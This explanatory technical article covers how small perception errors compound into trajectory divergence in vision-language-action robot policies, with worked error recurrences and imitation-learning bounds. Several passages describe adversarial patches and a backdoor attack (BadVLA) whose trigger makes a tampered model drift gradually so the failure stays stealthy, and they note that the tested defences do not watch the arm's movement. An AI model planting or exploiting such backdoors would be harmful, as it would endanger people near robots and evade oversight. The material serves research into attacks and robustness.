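# How small perception errors build into gradual trajectory divergence in robot manipulation

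## From camera image to arm movement

Robot manipulation is the grasping, moving and placing of objects by a robot, usually with a jointed arm that carries a gripper. Engineers used to build such systems from separate programs for recognising objects, planning a path and following it. Many research systems now use a single trained neural network instead. This network is a *policy*, a learned function that maps what the robot observes to its next movement. A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions.

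A VLA moves a robot arm in many small steps during a task, using a new camera image for each step. Blur, fog or a strange object in view can shift each movement slightly. The arm may then start normally, drift off course and miss its target only near the end. *Trajectory divergence* is the growing distance between the gripper's path in such a run and its path in a clean reference run.

### One control cycle

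Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, timed their models on the instruction "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket", which will serve as the running example. The arm has to reach a tin of soup, close the gripper around it, lift it, carry it over and let go. Suppose that the grasp tolerates 20 mm of error: within 20 mm of the ideal position the gripper holds the tin, and beyond that it knocks the tin over or closes on air. (The 20 mm is an assumed round number. The true margin depends on the width of the tin and the opening of the gripper.)

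The cycle starts with a camera image of the table and the text of the instruction. In *OpenVLA* (2024), an open model with seven billion parameters that many later experiments build on, a vision encoder turns the 224-by-224-pixel image into a list of vectors, one for each small patch. A projector converts these vectors into a format the language model can process together with the words of the instruction. The vectors inside the network at this stage, before it outputs an action, are the *latent representation*. They serve the same purpose as a map of the scene in an older system, but they don't list positions explicitly, such as "tin: 31 cm ahead, 4 cm left", so a person can't spot an error in them by looking for a wrong coordinate.

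The model computes an action from the latent representation. A controller drives the arm's joints to carry out the action, the camera takes a new image, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this *closed loop* operation, because each action changes the scene in the next image. OpenVLA runs about six cycles a second on one high-end consumer graphics card.

A closed loop lets a policy correct its errors but doesn't guarantee that it will. In a scooping task on a real two-armed robot, Kim and colleagues saw the policy RDT-1B fail to put the bowl in place and then pour the ingredients anyway, into empty space. They suspected that it relied too heavily on the robot's joint readings and too little on the images. Another policy, π0, missed its first grasp of a green pepper and tried again.

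### Why displacements add up

The action is usually a list of seven numbers:

$$a = (\Delta x,\ \Delta y,\ \Delta z,\ \Delta r_x,\ \Delta r_y,\ \Delta r_z,\ g)$$

The first three move the *end effector*, the gripper or tool at the end of the arm, along the three axes of space. The next three rotate it, and the last opens or closes the gripper. The Δ signs matter most here. The policy does not output the position of the tin. It outputs something like "3 mm forward and 1 mm down from the present position", and the position at step $T$ is therefore the starting position plus every displacement since:

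$$p_T = p_0 + d_0 + d_1 + \dots + d_{T-1}$$

Every term stays in this sum, so an extra 0.5 mm to the left at step 3 still displaces the gripper at step 100 unless a later command cancels it. If every step added the same 0.5 mm error and nothing corrected it, the gripper would be 20 mm off after 40 steps, which is the limit of what the grasp tolerates.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) apply the same arithmetic to calibration in *Probing Invisible Actuation Shifts for Test-Time Calibration of Visuomotor Policies*. They model the movement along each axis as the command times a gain, plus a constant drift that an outside force such as a payload can cause. Before each task, the arm runs a 30-step routine in free space whose commands sum to zero on every axis. In their model, the remaining displacement is 30 times the drift per step. They study a fault in execution, where the first camera image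 looks normal and the command is right but the movement is wrong. A perception error enters the sum one stage earlier, so the arm correctly carries out a wrong command.

Of the other four numbers, three are rotations. These also accumulate, but their order matters, so the angles add exactly only when the arm turns about a single axis. The fourth, the gripper command, does not accumulate. It opens or shuts the gripper, and one wrong value while the gripper is holding the tin makes it drop the tin immediately.

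### Chunks, rollouts and the LIBERO benchmark

Many newer policies predict several actions from one observation, called an *action chunk*. OpenVLA-OFT, Kim and colleagues' faster revision of OpenVLA, predicts eight actions in its simulation tests, and the robot executes all eight before the model processes another image. *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2026) uses the other common arrangement, in which the robot executes only the first part of a chunk before the policy predicts a new one. In both arrangements, new images cannot influence part of the movement. For the soup tin, an error of 0.5 mm per step becomes 4 mm over an eight-step chunk, and the policy receives five images rather than forty before the error reaches 20 mm.

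A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, from the first observation to success or timeout, and the *success rate* is the share of rollouts that succeed. Much of the evidence on VLAs comes from LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated household tasks. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the set to study how robots keep learning new skills, and supplied 50 human demonstrations for each task. Researchers mostly test VLAs on four suites of ten tasks each: Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, the last also known as LIBERO-10. The simulator ends a rollout as a success once all of the task's conditions hold, for instance that the soup is in the basket. A rollout that reaches the step limit first, 600 steps in the original experiments, times out and counts as a failure.

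The best policies complete nearly all LIBERO rollouts on clean images. OpenVLA-OFT completes 97.1%, compared with 76.5% for the original OpenVLA after training on the same suites. Because the best policies rarely fail on clean images, their failures on corrupted images are easier to attribute to the corruption. Performance falls when conditions change. *$\widetilde{\varepsilon}$: Does Initial Noise Induce Directional Bias in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) reports success rates for the VLA π0.5 of 93.8% on LIBERO and 71.8% on LIBERO-Plus, a perturbed version of the benchmark.

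Success rate scores each rollout as all or nothing, which is a weakness when studying gradual failure. A rollout that drifts by 19 mm and still grasps the tin scores the same as a perfect one. An arm that lurches into the table on its first movement scores zero, and so does one that drifts for several hundred steps before it misses.

### Three kinds of corrupted view

*Ordinary image corruption* changes only the camera image and leaves the policy as its developers trained it. Nobody selects the corruption for its effect on the policy. Lee and colleagues applied several kinds of blur and a fog effect to camera images, and on a real robot they also switched off the lights or covered a camera partway through the task.

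An *adversarial patch* also leaves the model unchanged. It is a region of the image optimised to mislead the model, while most of the image remains correct. In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) placed a small, colourful patch within the camera's view.

A *backdoor trigger* requires changes to both the model and the image. An attacker tampers with the model before its owner deploys it, and the tampering has no visible effect until a particular visual pattern comes into view. The pattern has little effect on its own. In *BadVLA* (2025), untampered models completed at least 93% of their LIBERO runs with the pattern in the image. The clean reference for a triggered run should therefore be a run of the same tampered model without the pattern in view.

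*BadVLA* (May 2025) reported that triggered runs begin normally, then drift from the intended path and end in a failed grasp. It inferred that this gradual disruption makes the attack stealthier.

The first statement is an observation about paths, and the second is a prediction about the people or systems watching them. The defences in the paper's main experiments were image compression, added noise and further training of the model, none of which monitors the arm's movement.

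### Four quantities called "small"

The phrase "a small perception error" can refer to any of four things, which researchers measure at different points of the control cycle.

| Quantity | What one compares | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the image | The clean and the corrupted picture of one scene | Share of the picture affected, or difference in pixel values |
| Latent shift | The latent representations of those two pictures | Distance or angle between vectors |
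| Action deviation | The actions that the policy outputs for clean and corrupted views of the same state | Millimetres, degrees, or a fraction of the allowed range |
| Accumulated displacement | The position of the gripper in the corrupted run and in its clean reference | Millimetres |

A small change at one stage can come with a large change at the next. *BadVLA* tested trigger patterns that covered between 1% and 10% of the image and found a large shift in the latent representation. It measured the cosine similarity between the representations of clean and triggered inputs, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The similarity was 0.98 before the network was tampered with and 0.21 afterwards. A normal-looking start to a run is therefore not evidence that little has changed inside the network.

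A change that covers the whole image can also have little effect on success, depending on the policy. In the LIBERO-10 tests of Lee and colleagues, fog lowered the success rate of one VLA, GR00T N1.7, only from 81.5% to 78.0%, a difference that could be chance with 200 rollouts per condition. The same fog lowered the success rate of another VLA, SmolVLA, from 71.5% to 46.0%.

The direction of a latent shift affects the robot's action more than its size does. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models (2026)* describes an experiment in which researchers shifted the latent representation of OpenVLA-OFT by equal amounts in different directions. Shifts along a direction calculated to affect gripper height had a median effect of 9.8 mm over 20 test states, compared with 0.6 mm for shifts along random directions. A blurred image might shift the representation in either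 kind of direction, so the size of the shift alone would not be enough to predict the arm's error.

Action deviation should be measured between the policy's outputs for a clean and a corrupted image of the same state, because a policy should act differently in different places. If the corrupted run has already drifted 10 mm to the left, a good policy should now steer right, and a comparison with the clean run at the same step would count that correction as an error. Even with the state matched, the baseline is above zero, because the policy also revises its plan when every image is clean. Lee and colleagues compared actions at 1,000 moments when a corruption began, using the policy's prediction from the clean image as the reference. Predictions from the corrupted image lay at a median distance of 1.294 from the reference. The unused remainder of the previous chunk, which the policy had planned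 from an earlier clean image, lay at 0.643. Revising the plan on clean images therefore accounts for about half of the deviation measured with the corrupted image.

Wang and colleagues use a related measure, the normalised action discrepancy. For each of the seven numbers, they divide the difference between the model's output and the correct value by the largest difference that the allowed range permits, then average the results. If the correct command is 0 on a scale from −1 to 1 and the model outputs 0.05, the discrepancy on that axis is 0.05. They also note that OpenVLA-style models divide the range of each number into 256 bins, so an error of one bin changes the value by only about 0.007 and has minimal effect in practice. This is reasonable for an isolated error, but errors in the same direction at every step add up in the arm's total displacement.

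The steering experiment in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* also shows accumulation in closed loop. While the arm was heading for a white mug, the researchers repeated their push each time the policy made a new plan, six times in 2.4 seconds. Without any push, the gripper ended 11.8 cm from the mug. Pushes away from the mug increased that distance to 20 cm, and pushes towards it reduced it to 9 cm. The policy kept to its task and still approached the white mug, but the pushes bent its path by several centimetres. The researchers chose an effective direction for these pushes and recalculated it for every new state, so we can infer little from them about how far an ordinary blur would move the arm.

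The 20 mm limit for the soup tin applies only to accumulated displacement, and only when the gripper closes. A 30 mm detour halfway to the tin does no harm if the arm has come back by then.

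## How a small error fades, adds up or grows in a control loop

The last part of the network, the *action head*, turns the latent representation into actions the robot can execute. According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, the action head in OpenVLA-OFT is a small network with no randomness, so the same latent vectors always produce the same eight actions. A corrupted camera image can therefore change the movement only by changing these vectors.

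### From latent shift to action deviation

A short stretch of a smooth curve is almost a straight line, and the same holds for the action head. If the latent shift is small, the change in the action is roughly a slope times the shift:

$$\text{action deviation} \approx J\,\Delta z$$

Here $\Delta z$ is the latent shift and $J$ is the *Jacobian* of the action head, a table of slopes. Each slope is the change in one number of the action per unit change in one number of the latent representation.

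Suppose the latent representation had only two numbers, and the sideways command changed by 2 mm per unit of the first and 0.1 mm per unit of the second. A shift of 0.5 in the first number would move the gripper 1 mm too far to the left, while the same shift in the second would move it 0.05 mm. Reversing the sign of either shift would move the gripper to the right instead.

OpenVLA-OFT maps the 229,376 latent numbers at this stage to 56 output numbers (eight actions of seven numbers each), so to first order, at least 229,320 independent directions in the latent space have no effect on the actions. This fits the small effect of random shifts in the steering experiment on the same model.

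The opposite mismatch may also occur. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) proposes that phrases for directions lie close together in the latent space, so swapping one for another barely shifts the representation but changes the action a lot. This hypothesis is about changed instructions and may not apply to blurred images.

An overall sensitivity score doesn't show how the effect of an error depends on its direction. *LCLA* (2026) calculates that, in one navigation policy, a shift in the latent representation changes the action head's output by at most 0.77 times the size of the shift. The policy's success rate stayed at 100% under moderate latent noise and fell to 75.5% at three times that noise level. However, the noise was random and equally strong in all directions, so the test doesn't show what happens when every image shifts the representation in the same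 direction. A more direct method is to change the input along one direction and compare the outputs before and after, as *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (2026) does with the random noise from which some policies generate actions. For a blurred image, the equivalent is to measure how much the blur changes the action.

The formula holds only for small shifts. After tampering, *BadVLA* measured a similarity of 0.21 between the clean and triggered representations. This corresponds to an angle of about 78 degrees, which is far too large for a linear approximation to be reliable.

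Policies such as π0 generate actions by *flow matching*, which refines random noise into an action chunk over several denoising steps (ten in π0). For these policies, Tae and Lee (2026) found in *DRIFT* that adversarial patches aimed at the earliest denoising steps caused the largest divergence. They measured this divergence in the refinement of a single chunk, not along the gripper's path.

### Three values of one number

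The action deviation is the error that enters the loop at one step. To follow it over many steps, take a single axis, left to right, and let $e(t)$ be the gripper's position error after $t$ steps. Suppose that the policy corrects a tenth of the present error at each step, while the corrupted image adds another 1 mm in the same direction. Nine tenths of the old error survive, and the new error joins them:

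$$e(t+1) = a\,e(t) + b$$

The number $a$ is the share of the error that survives correction, 0.9 in this case, and $b$ is the new error per step, 1 mm. Starting from zero, the error is 1 mm after one step, 1.9 mm after two and 2.71 mm after three. After $t$ steps it is

$$e(t) = b\,(1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^{t-1})$$

The outcome depends mostly on whether $a$ is less than, equal to or greater than 1. In the table, $b$ is always 1 mm. All the values are illustrative and do not come from a robot.

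| Share that survives | After 5 steps | After 20 steps | After 50 steps | When the error reaches 20 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 0.9$ | 4.1 mm | 8.8 mm | about 10 mm | Never |
| $a = 1$ | 5 mm | 20 mm | 50 mm | Step 20 |
| $a = 1.05$ | 5.5 mm | 33 mm | about 209 mm | Step 15 |

With $a = 0.9$, the error levels off at $b/(1-a)$, or 10 mm, where the policy removes 1 mm per step and the corruption adds 1 mm. Control theorists call this *contraction*. If the corruption stops, the 10 mm error shrinks to less than 1 mm in 22 steps. With $a = 1$, the policy corrects nothing, so the errors add up and the displacement remains after the corruption stops. With $a = 1.05$, the policy's reaction enlarges the error, which keeps growing even after the corruption stops. After five steps, the three runs are still within 1.5 mm of one another.

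Both the robot and the policy contribute to $a$. *DRAP* (2026) separates the two contributions in a more general formula, in which a table of numbers replaces $a$:

$$A + B J_{\pi}$$

$A$ describes what happens to an error if the commands stay the same, $J_\pi$ describes how the policy changes its command in response to the error, and $B$ describes how a command moves the arm. In the one-axis example, $A$ is 1 because a displaced gripper stays displaced, and $B$ is 1 because the arm executes each command exactly. For every millimetre of error to the left, the policy steers 0.1 mm to the right, so $J_\pi$ is −0.1 and $A + BJ_\pi$ is 0.9. If the policy instead steered 0.05 mm further to the left, the sum would be 1.05. The sign of the policy's response therefore determines whether the error shrinks or grows in this example. A formal bound such as the one in *SegDiff* (2026) ignores that sign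 because it adds only the sizes of the terms, so it would give 1.1 for the policy that corrects the error.

### Measured growth rates

Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, estimated the equivalent of $a$ on twelve simulated manipulation tasks. Goyal disturbed a single action by about as much as the policy's usual prediction error, then tracked the distance between the disturbed run and an undisturbed one. Since no new error enters after that action, $b$ is zero and any later growth in the distance reflects $a$.

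When the robot replayed the remaining actions without new observations, the median rate on each task corresponded to $a$ between 1.006 and 1.026 over 24 steps. The median rates were higher over the first eight steps of action chunks from single-task policies, corresponding to $a$ between about 1.05 and 1.12. The gap typically grew quickly and then levelled off. A constant $a$ of 1.05 is therefore realistic for a few steps, but the 209 mm in the table was calculated by applying it for 50.

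In the test more relevant to a closed loop, the policy received a new observation and replanned at every step. Goyal counted a state as stable if the measurement was precise enough to trust and the error at least halved over 24 steps, which requires $a$ to be about 0.97 or lower. Only 3 to 88 states per task passed. The others showed growth or no clear change. By this measure, $a = 0.9$ is optimistic, since it would shrink an error to about a twelfth of its size over the same 24 steps. The test is strict in one respect, because it counts two different routes to the same object as a remaining gap even if both lead to a good grasp.

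A single value of $a$ can't describe a whole task either. *DyQ-VLA* (Zheng, Cao et al., 2026) injected action errors of equal size into runs of VLAs, and the resulting deviations grew, faded or persisted depending on the step. In two runs given the same offset at different moments, the arm recovered in one and failed in the other. Changing only the direction of the offset could also change the outcome.

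### Consistent errors and random errors

The recurrence so far adds 1 mm in the same direction every time. Suppose instead that a coin toss decides at each step whether the error goes left or right, and that $a = 1$. The square of the total displacement is then

$$e(T)^2 = \sum_i b_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} b_i b_j$$

The 50 squared errors contribute 50 mm² to the squared displacement, whatever their signs. If all errors have the same sign, the products of the 1,225 pairs contribute another 2,450 mm², which makes 2,500 mm² and a displacement of 50 mm. If the signs are random, the products cancel on average, and the typical displacement is the square root of 50, about 7 mm. The typical displacement would then take 400 steps to reach the 20 mm that the soup-tin grasp tolerates, compared with 20 steps when all errors have the same sign.

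Zheng and colleagues applied the same formula to errors from *quantization*, the rounding of a network's internal numbers to save memory and time. They used an averaged Jacobian to convert each rounding error into a rotation error of the gripper, then computed one total with the signs kept, so that opposite errors could cancel, and another from the sizes alone. In 200 LIBERO runs, both totals correlated strongly with the gripper's actual rotation error, but only the signed total consistently followed its rises and falls. The experiment covers every step from latent shift to accumulated error, but for rounding errors rather than corrupted images.

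Errors that look random may be consistent for part of a run. Some VLAs generate each chunk of actions from random noise. According to *$\widetilde{\varepsilon}$*, this noise pushes the actions in a systematic direction, closely aligned with the noise's average over time. Suppose a coin toss sets the direction of the 1 mm error once per eight-action chunk. After 48 steps, the typical displacement is about 20 mm, compared with 7 mm if the coin is tossed at every step.

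A misread position is a consistent error that stronger correction doesn't reduce, because the policy is steering accurately towards the wrong place. Suppose the corrupted image makes the soup tin appear 10 mm to the left of its true position, and the policy moves a tenth of the remaining distance at each step. The error is 1 mm after the first step and approaches 10 mm. A policy that covered half the remaining distance per step would have $a = 0.5$ and $b = 5$ mm, and would approach the same 10 mm sooner.

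*Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) shows that a stiffer joint controller pulls the arm back to its target more strongly but also passes on more of the policy's error. In the paper's equation, if the policy's target is off by a constant amount, the arm settles off by that same amount, whatever the stiffness.

*Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (Malili, 2026) tested constant misreadings of an object's position in two simulated tasks. The policies received the position as numbers, and some had been trained with random noise in those numbers. In tests of single actions, the noise-trained policies reacted less to a change in the reading than policies trained on clean data did. On one task, one type of policy trained with 12 mm of noise reacted only about a quarter as strongly as the clean-trained policies. It appeared to have learned that the arm's own position is a clue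 to the object's, because human demonstrators steer towards the object.

This protection weakened in a closed loop. Malili shifted the object's reported position by 10 mm for the whole run and recorded where the gripper was when it first closed. All 15 eligible policies followed the false reading more than their single-action scores suggested, and eight followed it fully by a preset criterion. In a closed loop, the policy moves the arm, so the arm's position reflects earlier misreadings and is no longer independent evidence. Small action deviations at single states are therefore weak evidence that a policy will resist a constant error. The noise and offsets were synthetic, and nobody has yet established how far the result holds for image-based policies.

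For image-based VLAs, we need to know whether a given blur or patch pushes the arm in one direction for many steps. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) lists such persistent deviations among the possible reasons for poor recovery after an attack.

### A quiet start followed by divergence

If $a$ changes with the size of the error, a run can start normally, stay close to its clean reference for some time and then depart from it. None of the three regimes, where $a$ is fixed, quite matches this pattern. With $a = 0.9$ the run never departs, and with $a = 1.05$ the departure accelerates from the beginning.

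A small error would plausibly grow under a policy trained on human demonstrations, because the policy learns mainly from states that the demonstrators visited. As *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) notes, an early error may take the robot to a state that was rare in the demonstrations, where another error is more likely. Researchers call error *compounding* when it grows because earlier mistakes lead to states where later mistakes are larger or more likely.

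Keep $a = 0.9$ and $b = 1$ mm, and suppose that the training data run out 8 mm from the intended path. Beyond that distance the policy makes a further error of 0.15 mm for every millimetre of excess:

$$e(t+1) = 0.9\,e(t) + 1 + 0.15\,\max(0,\ e(t) - 8)$$

| Step | Error with the extra term | Error without it | Growth in the next step, with the extra term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 mm | 6.5 mm | 0.35 mm |
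| 16 | 8.1 mm | 8.1 mm | 0.21 mm |
| 24 | 10.1 mm | 9.2 mm | 0.31 mm |
| 30 | 12.2 mm | 9.6 mm | 0.41 mm |
| 44 | 20.3 mm | 9.9 mm | 0.81 mm |
| 66 | 51.6 mm | 10.0 mm | 2.38 mm |

The error passes 8 mm at step 16, 20 mm at about step 44 and 50 mm at about step 66. Without the extra term, it would never exceed 10 mm. The corrupted image adds the same 1 mm at every step, so the late acceleration comes entirely from the policy's behaviour outside its training data. Each extra millimetre of error becomes 0.9 mm at the next step when the error is below 8 mm, and 1.05 mm when it is above.

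The error grows most slowly just as the run crosses the boundary. It grows by 1 mm in the first step but by only 0.21 mm in the step after the crossing, because the correction is by then almost as large as the corruption. Eight steps later the gripper is still less than 1 mm from where it would be in the harmless version.

Small differences in the corruption can decide the outcome. At 0.8 mm of new error per step, the gripper never passes the 8 mm boundary, but at 0.85 mm it crosses at step 27 and reaches 20 mm at step 80. Two images that look equally blurred to a person could therefore lead to different outcomes.

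Whether the grasp succeeds also depends on when the policy closes the gripper on the soup tin. The grasp succeeds at step 40, when the error is about 17 mm, but fails at step 50, when the error has grown to about 26 mm.

In this example, removing the corruption helps only if it happens before the error passes 24 mm, at step 49. With $b = 0$, an error below 24 mm shrinks, but a larger one keeps growing even though every image is now clean.

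*Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) presents a related model based on how often errors occur instead of how large they are. Each mistake raises the probability of further mistakes by a fixed amount, until the robot errs at every step. Both models assume the feedback they illustrate, so neither is evidence that real robots fail this way.

*BadWAM* (2026) attacked world-action models, which predict how the scene will change as well as what the robot should do. Failed runs accumulated substantially larger action shifts than successful ones, and the first action did not have to be obviously wrong. The paper suggests progressive drift as the explanation. This is plausible, but a robot that has already knocked something over is in an unfamiliar state, where the attack may alter its actions more. Some of the larger shifts could therefore be a result of failure rather than its cause.

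### Where a smooth model breaks down

The recurrence describes one position error that changes smoothly. A gripper can move in three directions and rotate in three, and an error in one can add to an error in another. Suppose the gripper starts with a tilt error of 5 degrees, the loop corrects both tilt and sideways position with $a = 0.9$, and each degree of tilt moves the gripper an extra 0.5 mm sideways per step. The position error starts at zero and climbs to almost 10 mm after about ten steps before it fades. It would cross the 8 mm boundary even though each error would shrink on its own.

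Rotation and position may also follow different patterns. Zheng and colleagues injected disturbances with two VLAs and on two simulated benchmarks, and found that rotation errors drifted steadily towards larger values while position errors stayed scattered around a stable average. A one-axis model of position would not capture the rotation drift.

Contact is a bigger omission. In free space, a gripper that is 3 mm off course can move back. If the same 3 mm makes a finger catch the rim of the soup tin, the tin tips over and the robot faces a different task. In real-robot tests of picking, placing and hanging up mugs, *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering* (2026) traced failures mainly to misaligned grasps, errors in locating objects and small execution errors close to contact.

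The gripper command also fits poorly into a smooth model, because a slight change in the network's output can switch it from open to closed. *Let It Be Simple* (2026) calculated how strongly a policy's actions respond to changes in its starting noise at each frame of four LIBERO demonstrations. The response peaked when the gripper opened or closed. This suggests that an error of fixed size could matter much more at those moments than halfway through a reach, although the calculation concerned noise in the action generator rather than a corrupted image.

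Tae and Lee describe a failure of this abrupt kind. In five runs with their patch in view, π0 closed the gripper within the first seven steps, compared with around step 46 in the clean runs. The arm kept moving with the gripper closed, and its closest approach to the bowl averaged 18.6 cm. The position error grew during these runs, but the grasp had failed almost at the start. Failures also rose abruptly with the patch's strength. With changes to pixel values of up to 5% of their range, the attack broke at most 8.2% of the tasks that the policy could otherwise do, but at 10% it broke 97%.

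Many tasks also have separate stages, and a policy can move on to the next stage even though the previous one failed. RDT-1B, for example, poured ingredients where the bowl should have been. Returning the gripper to its intended path after that would eliminate the position error, but the ingredients would still be on the table.

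## What the theorems on imitation learning say, and the effect of action chunks

The policy in the last worked example failed because its training data covered only states within 8 mm of the intended path. Theorists have studied how quickly such failures can worsen as a task gets longer. Their results are also relevant to the design choice, made in many VLAs, to execute several actions per image.

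### Why a policy meets unfamiliar states

*Imitation learning* trains a policy on recordings of an expert, often a person steering the robot by remote control. Its simplest form, *behaviour cloning*, treats each recorded moment as a separate example and trains the policy to predict the expert's action from the image. In standard machine learning, a model that does well on its training examples should do about as well on new ones from the same source.

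A robot's own actions determine what it sees next, so an early error can lead it to views that few of the training recordings contain. This mismatch between the inputs in training and the inputs in use is called *covariate shift*. A robot policy can cause it even when the camera images are perfectly clean.

### A bound that grows with the square of the task length

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Take a task of $T$ steps in which each step costs between 0 and 1, for instance 1 whenever the robot is not where it should be. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average probability per step that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, measured in the states that the expert visits. If $J$ is the expected total cost, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi^*$ the expert, then

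$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

A short argument leads to this bound. Until its first mistake, the policy passes through the same states as the expert, so the measured error rates apply. If the rate at step $t$ is $\varepsilon_t$, the probability that the first mistake happens at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$. After that the robot may be in states where nobody has measured the policy, so we assume the worst, a cost of 1 at every remaining step. There are at most $T$ of these, which gives

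$$\text{extra cost} \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\, T = T \cdot T\varepsilon = T^2\varepsilon$$

A policy that makes one mistake per thousand steps loses at most 10 steps in a 100-step task and at most 360 in a 600-step task, 600 being the step limit in the original LIBERO experiments. If it recovered immediately from every mistake, it would lose only 0.1 steps in the shorter task and 0.6 in the longer one.

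Growth close to this worst case occurs in some problems. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. In training it receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own prediction of that item. With an error rate of 0.1% in training, the formula for this example gives 4.7 expected mistakes in 100 predictions and 17.7 in 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the expected mistakes.

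### How DAgger improves the bound

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), an algorithm that collects training data in the states the policy itself reaches. It first trains a policy on ordinary demonstrations. The policy then attempts the task, and the expert labels each state it visits with the action the expert would have taken. DAgger adds these labels to the earlier data, trains a new policy on everything and repeats. If an early policy tends to drift to the left of the soup tin, the next one learns from examples of how to steer back from there.

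For the best policy from enough rounds, the bound becomes

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + \text{a constant}$$

Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the average imitation error of the best single policy on the states from all $N$ rounds. The number $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it.

The factor $uT$ comes from comparing runs in which the policy starts the task and the expert takes over partway. A run in which the policy controls the first 40 steps differs in expected cost from one in which it controls the first 39 only if the policy and the expert disagree at step 40, and each disagreement adds at most $u$. Moving the handover through the whole task takes $T$ comparisons, and the differences add up to at most $uT$ times the average rate of disagreement.

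The improvement depends on whether the expert can recover. If the gripper is 5 mm off course in free space, a person can correct it in a few steps, so $u$ is small and the bound grows in proportion to $T$. If one wrong action knocks the tin off the table, the rest of the task may be lost. Then $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound again grows with the square of $T$. Because $u$ describes the expert, a small $u$ does not mean that the trained policy would recover.

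The proof also assumes that the training loss is strongly convex, which roughly means it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. The training losses of large neural networks generally aren't strongly convex, so the bound helps explain the mechanism in a VLA but isn't guaranteed to hold.

### Exponential growth with continuous actions

Both bounds count mistakes, which suits a game with a few buttons, where a policy can match the expert's action exactly. But a gripper command of 3.1 mm doesn't match one of 3.0 mm, so by this count even an excellent policy makes a mistake at almost every step. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the first bound is useless because it allows an extra cost of $T^2$, while the total cost can't exceed $T$. Rounding commands into bins, as OpenVLA does, makes exact matches possible, but the rounding error remains and may grow.

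Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, therefore measured errors by their size. They asked whether small errors stay small if the robot is very forgiving, and defined "forgiving" through *exponential stability*. Take two runs with states $x_t$ and $x'_t$ and commands $u_t$ and $u'_t$. The system is exponentially stable if there are constants $C \ge 1$ and $\rho$ between 0 and 1 such that, always,

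$$\|x_{t+1} - x'_{t+1}\| \le C\rho^{t}\,\|x_1 - x'_1\| + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{\,t-k}\,\|u_k - u'_k\|$$

The first term accounts for a difference in the starting state, and the second accounts for differences in the commands. The effect of each difference shrinks by a constant factor per step. With $C = 1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, this is the contracting case of the error recurrence.

The definition can apply to the robot alone, which then executes a fixed list of commands (*open loop*), or to the robot with the expert steering it. Simchowitz and colleagues required both to be stable, and both the expert and the robot to behave smoothly and without randomness. They proved that imitation can still fail badly. For a task of $H$ steps, they constructed a family of problems in which a policy can imitate the expert closely on the demonstrations, yet its error in use is at least proportional to

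$$1.05^{H} \times \text{(achievable error on the demonstrations)}$$

until it reaches a cap. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 5 for 32 steps and about 130 for 100. For every learning method that returns a sufficiently simple policy, at least one problem in the family produces this growth.

#### Two robots that look the same

The proof uses two imaginary robots, each with its own expert. In the demonstrations, the final approach always runs along a line where both robots and both experts behave identically, so the recordings can't be used to tell which robot the policy will control. The policy can copy an earlier movement only approximately, which leaves the robot slightly to one side of this line.

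Let $k$ be the policy's response to such a sideways error. With the settings from the paper's experiments, each step multiplies the error by $1.125 + k$ on one robot and by $-0.969 + k$ on the other. An error shrinks only if its multiplier lies between −1 and 1, an interval of width 2. The two multipliers are always 2.094 apart, so no choice of $k$ shrinks the error on both robots. The best compromise still enlarges the error by 4.7% per step on each robot, or about 98-fold in 100 steps.

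Both robots are stable when they receive no commands. On the first, a sideways error causes an error along the line, which then pushes the sideways error back. The policy cancels this push when it copies what the expert does on the line. The instability therefore comes from combining a stable robot with an imperfect copy of a stable expert. A learner that knew the robot's equations of motion could avoid it by considering only policies that stabilise that robot.

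If the robot is unstable without feedback, like a machine that has to balance, the possible growth factor rises to $2^H$. An error of 0.001 could then grow to 1 in about ten steps, and no method that learns only from the expert's recordings can rule this out in every case.

#### What the experiments found

Simchowitz and colleagues built a four-dimensional version of the stable problem and trained neural networks on 8,192 demonstrations. They tested the policies for up to 32 steps from 80 starting points, spread over five training runs. With ordinary behaviour cloning, the error when the policy controlled the system rose during training, even while the error on held-out demonstrations fell. Random commands caused larger errors at first, but the stable system kept damping those errors, and random commands eventually did better than every learned policy.

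More complex policies reduced the problem. Diffusion Policy, which generates actions by refining random noise, had smaller errors than behaviour cloning, and executing its actions in chunks of four or eight reduced them further. Plain behaviour cloning also provably avoids exponential error growth if the demonstrations cover a sufficiently broad spread of states around the expert's path and the expert stabilises the robot.

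The researchers designed the system in these tests to be difficult, so the 5% growth per step is not an estimate for robot arms. The tests still show that a low error on held-out demonstrations is poor evidence of stability.

### Which assumptions a real arm meets

Two of the assumptions fit robot manipulation well, because a real arm has continuous actions and a VLA usually learns without equations for how the arm and the objects move. Stability without feedback is less certain and depends on the type of command.

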